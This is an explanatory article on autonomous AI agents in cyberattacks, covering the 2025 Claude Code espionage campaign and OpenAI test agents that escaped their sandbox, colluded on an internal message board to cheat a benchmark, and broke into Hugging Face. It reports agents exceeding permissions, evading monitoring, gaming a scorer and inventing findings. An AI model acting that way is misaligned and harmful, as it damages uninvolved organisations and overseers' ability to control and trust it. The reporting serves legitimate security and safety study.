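# Autonomous AI agents in intrusions and social engineering: the documented cases and how the threat is measured

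## What counts as an attack by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal. Companies sell agents to write software, search the web and handle office work, and the same abilities can be used to break into computers. Since late 2025, AI companies, organisations that suffered intrusions, security firms and governments have described break-ins in which agents did most or all of the work, including some in which agents deceived people under false identities. In some cases a person had directed the agent at the victim, while in others the agent attacked a real organisation during a test exercise without anyone directing it to. The people reporting these events use "autonomous" and "first" in conflicting senses, and most of them have an interest in how the events are portrayed.

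### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, and the model writes its reasoning and a command. The harness runs the command and returns the result, such as a list of files or an error message, which the model uses to write its next command. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. Michael Clark of the security firm Sysdig told CyberScoop (2026) that attackers have scripted their work for years. A script follows steps that its author wrote in advance, whereas an agent can try something else when it hits an unexpected error.

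The tools that agents use are often ordinary software. A technical report by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer among the tools available to agents in the company's research environment. An agent can alternate between reasoning and using tools for hours without human intervention. In four test incidents that Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, analysed in September, the model did so for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run.

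A harness can also run many agents at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a harness that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It broke each intrusion into small jobs, passed them to separate instances of Claude and tracked progress over several days. The group used mostly standard open-source hacking tools and put its own development effort into connecting them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) expect the harness, which they call scaffolding, to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

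### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually begin an intrusion by learning which machines an organisation exposes and what runs on them. They then get in through a software flaw, a stolen credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system) or social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people). Once inside, they gain further access by collecting more credentials and moving from machine to machine (lateral movement). Finally, they take data or, in a ransomware attack, encrypt or destroy it and demand money.

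Two frameworks, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, give the stages of an attack standard names. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that both were built in retrospect to describe observed behaviour. They can therefore miss what is new about agents. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but the catalogue has no entry for an agent that links the stages by itself. The 2025 espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet received the maximum risk score of 100.

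In the same data, about 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. The sample covers only accounts with enough detail to map, so these shares may not hold for misuse in general. Although 80% of these accounts used Claude Code, an agent, they used it mostly for preparation, so access to an agent is not enough to classify an attack as one carried out by an agent.

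### Degrees of autonomy

What matters is who decides and who acts. Four degrees cover the documented cases:

| Role of the AI | Who picks the target | Who picks the steps | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person | A person | A person, using the AI's advice or code |
| Executor | A person | A person | The agent |
| Operator | A person | The agent, sometimes with human approval at set points | The agent |
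| Unsanctioned attacker | The agent | The agent | The agent |

Anthropic placed an earlier case from 2025, nicknamed "vibe hacking", close to the executor because people stayed involved and directed the work. The espionage campaign later that year was an operator case. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, agents executed or orchestrated most of the hacking operations, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show how the average criminal uses a chatbot.

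Researchers have published several finer scales, which differ widely on how autonomous current agents are. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses levels 0 to 3 and finds offensive systems concentrated at Level 3, where they largely operate without human approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, with full autonomy at the top, and cites work reporting that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale from the researcher Mirsky, on which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control back to a person. The agents in that study sent email and ran commands on their own but still ranked at L2. An agent could therefore break into a company unaided and still rank below L3 because it could not recognise when to hand over control.

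*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) separates five dimensions of autonomy and mostly avoids a single number. The dimensions are task duration, the range of possible actions, how open the environment is, the authority people delegate, and the ability to create further agents. The most practical rule for judging incidents comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures. It records the authority the agent exercised in the event, whatever autonomy the product's maker advertises.

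### "Fully autonomous" and "first"

Two accounts of the espionage campaign rest on the same facts but disagree about whether to call it "automated". Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. People approved the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. AI therefore did nearly all the labour, but people kept a good deal of control over the consequential decisions. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) presented the case as the first "fully automated" cyberattack, although Anthropic had named Claude's tendency to overstate and invent results as an obstacle to full autonomy. Three months later the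 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, cited the 80 to 90% figure and stated in the same passage that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world.

By the summer of 2026, several more attacks had been described as firsts. Sysdig's researchers called a ransomware operation they named JadePuffer the first that a language model ran from start to finish. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) put "no human at the keyboard" in its headline, but CyberScoop reported that the agent did not accomplish every step. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging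 Face Incident in Plain English* points out that "autonomous" here meant that nobody approved each step; people had still chosen the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. In August, SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) covered an intrusion in Taiwan that, according to CyberScoop, still required significant human work.

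These claims can all be true because each is qualified differently, by scale, type of crime, the absence of a human director, or the kind of victim. Comparing the cases by which decisions people kept for themselves is more informative.

### Directed and unsanctioned attacks

A directed attack is one that a person set an agent to carry out. The adviser, executor and operator roles all belong to directed attacks. An unsanctioned attack is one on a real system or person that nobody asked the agent to attack, usually while the agent is doing a test task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the phrase "unsanctioned action" in its *Incident Report* (2026), which describes test agents that went after real people and organisations. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

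Deciding what counts as an attack by an AI agent is harder than it looks, because these agents had usually been told to hack something. The typical task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told Claude it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were online by mistake, and Claude broke into real companies. Those attacks count as unsanctioned because nobody had asked Claude to attack those companies. Whether Claude believed its targets were fictional is a separate question and much harder to establish.

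The two kinds can look identical to the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an "attacker", and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test.

### Why the safeguards were off

Developers usually release a model with a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks suspected misuse for hacking. Guru and her colleagues write that Anthropic's filters block ransomware development and mass data theft in individual requests. Capability tests often run without these filters because they are meant to measure what the underlying model can do, and if requests were blocked, the result would reflect the filter instead. Developers then use the result to decide what protection the model needs before release. AISI left internet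 access open for a related reason, since a capable human attacker would have it too.

"Safeguards off" covers more than one configuration. Anthropic's models lacked classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's ran without production classifiers, and the models themselves refused fewer hacking requests. Ordinary customers get neither configuration, and Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about public products and better evidence about what happens inside laboratories and testing organisations, where people run models in these configurations.

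Filters also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly downloadable weights, on their own machines.

### Who reports, and what they can see

Nearly everything known about these attacks comes from organisations that took part in them or sell something related to them. To account for this, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) labels factual claims in company disclosures as preliminary unless someone has corroborated them independently. The label does not indicate whether a claim is plausible.

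The model's provider has the best view of the agent. It holds the prompts and the transcripts, which record the agent's reasoning, commands and results, so it can read what a person asked for. It cannot see an attacker's use of other companies' models, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, and if the attacker runs a downloadable model privately, there may be no provider watching. Transcripts can also be misleading. In July 2026 Anthropic called its test incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, largely because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

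A provider has reasons both to exaggerate an attack and to play it down. A sophisticated attack makes its model look powerful. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the 2026 disclosures were a publicity stunt, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* relays the view that Anthropic had inflated the autonomy of the 2025 campaign. But a provider also wants its models to appear safe, and the July account, which was more favorable to Claude, was the one that needed correcting.

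The victim has logs of what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was behind the agents. Some other victims did not notice they had been attacked. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusion. A victim also has reason to stress how new and fast its attacker was, though Hugging Face did describe the flaws in its own data processing. Its advice that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own infrastructure suits its business.

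Security firms work from traces on machines and files that attackers leave behind. The Israeli firm Dream found the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Such an archive can expose the harness in detail, but it holds only what the attackers stored there. These firms also sell protection, and some openly connect the threat to their business. depthfirst's *2026* (2026), a post by a security start-up, describes the company's founding mission and then calls the Hugging Face breach "undeniable evidence" that organisations must take the threat seriously.

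Governments mostly learn of attacks through notifications from companies or their own monitoring units, and they publish little. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the August case but, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), did not publicly attribute it to a state, an accusation that would have diplomatic consequences. Unusually for a government body, AISI ran the test in which the agents misbehaved, so it has full transcripts, but it was also reporting on its own lapse in monitoring. It also depends on the laboratories whose products it judges, because they give it access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted.

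## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. The company calls the attackers GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for attackers it has observed misusing AI. According to Anthropic, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into only a handful of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country.

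### Discovery and attribution

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated misuse detectors raised an alert, and staff began to investigate. The fullest account of what followed is Logan Graham's sworn testimony from December, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models could do if misused. He said the alert came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days, staff traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The attackers may therefore have been able to use some accounts for up to three and a half weeks.

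Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had put considerable resources into hiding its location and purpose. The operators had also lied to Claude about who they were. The sustained volume of their activity eventually led to their detection.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its November report did not explain why, but Graham and Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave some reasons. They said that the network the group used to reach its Claude accounts held technical evidence pointing to China, and that the targets fitted known Chinese interests. They also said the operators kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese holidays. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein added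 that infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that he could not reveal everything. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and an attacker can imitate a schedule. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has described it only in outline.

Some observers asked why a Chinese state group would use an American product whose maker could monitor its use. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network equipment company Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the group's place she would have built something in-house, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. The hackers' efforts at concealment count against that idea. Graham said the group used Claude because American models were the best available. Other descriptions attribute the campaign to China less firmly than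 Anthropic first did. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, uses the phrase "likely China nexus", and Anthropic itself wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026.

### What people decided and what the agents did

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did most in the first, and the agents' share grew from there.

| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
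|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each organisation and entered it into the harness |
| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel, keeping each operation separate | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested attack code, reported the results | Approved the move to exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
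| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| Documentation | Kept running records of systems, credentials and progress | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

The last phase mattered because an espionage group wants lasting access. Anthropic found evidence that the operators passed their footholds to other teams after the first intrusion had achieved its purpose. It did not say what those teams did or whether they used AI.

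The approvals left the agents more freedom than the table suggests. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude had already confirmed that its attack code worked before the operator approved using it. In its example of a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours logging in, copying account details, setting up a hidden account for later use, and downloading and sorting the results. The operator then spent five to twenty minutes reading the summary and approving what to take, a review that could stop the next step but not undo the earlier ones.

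It is less clear how often people stepped in. Anthropic's public summary estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, took this to mean four to six interventions in the whole operation. He also described the targets as American, although Anthropic had placed them in several countries. Anthropic's full report uses "campaign" both for the work against a single target and for the whole operation. If the summary's figure is for a single target, people made far more decisions in total, although the many failed attempts would have needed fewer.

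Klein described an even larger human role. He told CyberScoop that Claude moved on from scouting only after a person had reviewed what it found, and that people had built the harness. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," he said. Before any agent could start, someone had to set up servers, connect Claude to the hacking tools and write the software that tracked each operation. Klein called the case the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said in the same interview that the company had avoided calling it fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

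### What the 80–90% figure measures

Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but has described that work in several ways. In the full report it is "tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the public summary it is the campaign. Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and that the rest consisted of people reviewing its output and directing it. These could be very different quantities, since a count of tasks gives a ten-second scan the same weight as the decision to break into a ministry.

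The 80 to 90% figure is evidently not a share of time. In the break-in example, the operator worked for two to ten minutes and Claude for one to four hours, so people account for about 3 to 4% of the time. In the database theft, they account for 4 to 5%. On that measure AI did roughly 95% or more of the work, so Anthropic must have weighed tasks or effort in some other way, or included work that these examples leave out. The report contains no task count or formula, so the figure is an informed estimate by people who could see the logs, and nobody outside the company can recalculate it.

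The estimate rests partly on the pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second. That pace rules out someone typing each request into a chat window. But a harness running many agents against several targets can reach it even if each agent works at an ordinary speed, so the pace is weak evidence of how much judgement any one agent exercised. Anthropic also notes that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

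The one public correction also concerned the pace. The first version of the summary gave it as "thousands of requests per second". A day later Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which is orders of magnitude slower. The original figure had already spread. Within a day of the disclosure, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, used it in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* to ask how the attackers had paid for so much computing. Lee still used it after the December hearing as a central part of his argument that defenders cannot keep up.

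The percentage leaves out the work of building the harness and gives no extra weight to the decisions that people kept for themselves. It also includes in the AI's share work done by ordinary software, such as the scanners and password crackers that Claude ran. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which standard tools could have handled.

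Easterly was asking about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic's closest answer is its estimate, which Graham called preliminary, that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of about ten. This estimate describes the practical change better than the percentage does because it compares the campaign with what the group would otherwise have needed, but it leaves out the people who built the harness.

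Descriptions of the case differ on how autonomous the attack was. Anthropic's summary describes an attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the same events as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". The committee's phrase fits better because the attack had points that required human approval.

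### Invented results and failed intrusions

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to check every result carefully.

A false report about a system causes trouble for an attacker mainly in later steps. Each phase builds on the one before, so the report can send later agents after something that isn't there. It also makes the operator's approvals less reliable. An operator who spends ten minutes on a summary is trusting it to be true, and if it may be false, the operator has to check the raw results. That takes time and skill, and the work grows with the number of targets, which reduces the advantage of running many intrusions at once.

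Some false results are easier to catch than others. A password that does not work fails when someone tries it, and Claude was itself testing credentials against the victims' systems. A claim that a document is secret and valuable is harder to check, because the reader must know what is already public. Errors of this second kind matter a great deal to an intelligence service, because its aim is to obtain information.

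Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so it is unknown how much of the saved labour went into checking the agent's output. Bell saw a tension between the figure of 80 to 90% autonomy and the agent's fabrication of data. The two are compatible if the percentage counts all work performed, including worthless work, but not if it counts only useful results.

Anthropic also admitted that only a small number of the attempts succeeded. Bell read "a handful" out of 30 as a success rate of about 10 to 17%, and pointed out that this might reflect good defences or the weaknesses of the AI. The published evidence does not separate the two, and there is no figure for what a skilled human team would have achieved against the same organisations. A low rate may not have mattered to the group, because a failed attempt takes little human work when machines do most of the labour, and breaching a few government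 agencies and technology companies could justify the whole effort. Some press accounts confused targets with victims. CyberScoop, for example, reported in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations.

These limits applied to the Claude models of September 2025. Anthropic's figures don't cover how often later models invent results during an attack, so the case is not evidence that false results are still as large an obstacle to autonomy.

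### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers objected within days, most often because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher, made this complaint in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noting that good incident reports usually include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." In a post quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a researcher who writes as djnn asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk, and concluded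 that little of the report was verifiable. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories under information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath and said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing may protect those partners, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic. Anthropic could also have published the indicators. The Stack notes that the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier, in a report on the use of language models by a group it believed to be linked to China. Anthropic later published indicators for a Russian espionage group in its September 2026 report.

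Indicators would have settled only part of the dispute, however. A victim or an outside firm could have used them to confirm that the intrusions took place and perhaps who was behind them, but not that an AI did most of the work, because the evidence for that is in the prompts and transcripts, which Anthropic holds. Easterly asked for material of this kind, including prompts, code samples and failures, which bears more directly on what made the case unusual.

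Others distrusted Anthropic itself. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that one of its models could find complex flaws in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its fix.

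Anthropic did have something to gain. It presented the campaign as real-world confirmation of its own tests, which had shown cyber capability doubling in six months, and Graham used his testimony to argue for government testing of AI models and continued limits on chip exports to China. He did not ask Congress to restrict open models, as LeCun's accusation would suggest, and LeCun worked for a competitor. Anthropic also admitted in the report that attackers had got past its safeguards, that its model made things up and that most of the intrusions failed, all of which a pure advertisement would have left out. Those admissions make it hard to believe that the company invented the campaign, but they are weaker support for the exact percentage, which makes the model look more capable.

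Later publications have added detail but little independent confirmation. MITRE's entry puts Anthropic's account into standard terms without testing it. All 26 techniques and sub-techniques it lists cite the same single reference, and the descriptions follow Anthropic's report closely. Guru and colleagues compiled a longer list from Anthropic's internal records. It includes at least three techniques missing from MITRE's, among them remote logins between machines and the packing of stolen files, so Anthropic evidently holds evidence about the intrusions beyond what it published in November.

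Anthropic gave its account under oath at the December hearing, which made lying riskier but did not add another observer. Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for security engineering, testified beside Graham and referred to "the attack described by Anthropic". Some members of Congress went beyond that description. Magaziner called it the first AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government against the United States, whereas Graham's written statement described the targets as systems of foreign governments and global companies. Neither the hearing nor MITRE's entry supplies any of the kinds of corroboration Bell had listed: indicators that outsiders could analyse, statements from victims, confirmation by a government agency, or review by independent researchers.

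### How new the campaign was

Beaumont also argued that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing security products could detect them. Graham largely agreed, telling Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The use of AI also had precedents. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar harness that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. That August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described both the "vibe hacking" extortion case and a Chinese attacker who used Claude across nearly all the tactics in MITRE's catalogue.

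Anthropic's claim that the campaign was the first of its kind is therefore narrower than many headlines suggested. It depends on the combination of a state group, real victims, operations against many targets at once, and an agent that linked the stages together with only occasional human approval. Nobody has pointed to an earlier public case with all of these features, and CyberScoop also believed this was the first known case of a state using such a process in successful attacks.

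How much the combination matters depends on how much work it saves the attacker. Card thought the alarm misplaced, since many organisations still fail to enforce decent passwords or patch their servers and lose to attackers with simple scripts. That is a fair point about where defenders should spend their effort, but it also suggests why automated labour is valuable to attackers. If ordinary weaknesses are widespread, an operator who can search 30 organisations at once can find more of them. Saade accepted that Claude gave the group speed and scale, and asked whether those would be enough to draw other hackers to language models despite the models' faults. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

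## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. No person had chosen the company as a target, whereas the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign chose every victim themselves. The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nine days passed between the first command they ran on the workers and the discovery that they were OpenAI's.

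The evidence for this intrusion is better than for the espionage campaign. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each published an account, and the outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They had no direct internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but most ran on an unreleased research model of comparable size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

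### Warnings from May to early July

According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour began in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board.

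By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server itself. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded connected the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders found the break-in only after the agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests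 on 7 July. Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. This understates the problem. The rebuild fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the company restarted the same benchmark with the same research model within two days, and the agents set up a new message board on the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI is the only source for this early history, because the outside researchers' remit did not cover the events in May.

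### The attack, 9–13 July

The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran there. Hugging Face later recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them. Its first disclosure had reported "more than 17,000" events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of that reconstruction, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts. The table lists the daily counts alongside the main events in OpenAI's report.

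| Date | Actions recovered | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take control of the outside machine |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posts them for the others |
| 11 July | 7,677 | A malicious dataset exposes internal credentials in the early morning; agents run their first commands on a production worker in the afternoon |
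| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents hold administrator-level access to several groups of servers and download private benchmark data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download source code; Hugging Face cuts them off |

The Decoder reported that the 17,600 actions took two and a half days, but Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about four and a half. Two and a half days is roughly how long the agents spent inside Hugging Face's production systems, starting in the early morning of 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions came before then, so the total overstates the activity Hugging Face had to deal with. The total also omits anything the agents did that didn't pass through the machine whose logs survived.

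A third party was renting the outside machine from the cloud provider Modal and had left it open to the internet. Early accounts implied that Modal itself had been a victim, but Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face amended its post on 29 July to say it was not. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and read the other two without using them in the attack.

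Once the agents could run commands on one worker, they gained administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached production.

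The agents did little lasting harm considering how much access they had. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted apps, and verified that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. The damage was probably small because of what the agents were looking for. By 12 July they had credentials for the production database, and a criminal with the same access could have taken much more.

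### How matching credentials joined two investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. It thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an unrestricted downloadable model, but both guesses were wrong.

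The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not suspect its own agents.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package server. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model. Those agents had found keys and code left by earlier ones and used them to regain administrator rights. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and by then agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's announcement two days later said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the attack on OpenAI, but OpenAI had not noticed the break-in at Hugging Face.

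OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July. Its investigators had found that the agents stored files using an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

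OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials made a common origin possible, since two intruders can steal the same key. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package server, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they compared it only because OpenAI was trying to clean up what it thought was its own problem.

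OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder noted. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models by 23 July, but it found one more version still running on 29 July. It has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, although it designed that system knowing what it had missed.

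### How the agents worked together

OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

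OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 took part in the message board, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and roughly 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent reproduced an attack that other agents had developed and ran code on a production worker, and other Sol agents read private data. A model that the public can buy, running without its usual filters, could therefore carry out part of the intrusion once another agent had worked out how.

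An agent started the main board that evening, 8 July, after concluding that its task had no legitimate solution. It named itself PHASEONE10841 and left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part. Most early messages were questions, but soon the agents were mainly trading ways to cheat. PHASEONE10841 passed its research to a second agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

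The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They could use messages to name the owner of a tool, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. These rules often failed, and agents got in each other's way.

Working together let the agents run experiments that would have made no sense for an agent alone. Some deliberately ended their own runs, or risked breaking the program they had to attack, so that others could learn how the benchmark responded. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to take such risks. The collective reached several technical milestones that METR thinks a single agent would probably have missed. But it never found a general way past the benchmark's scorer in the period examined, and METR thinks some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

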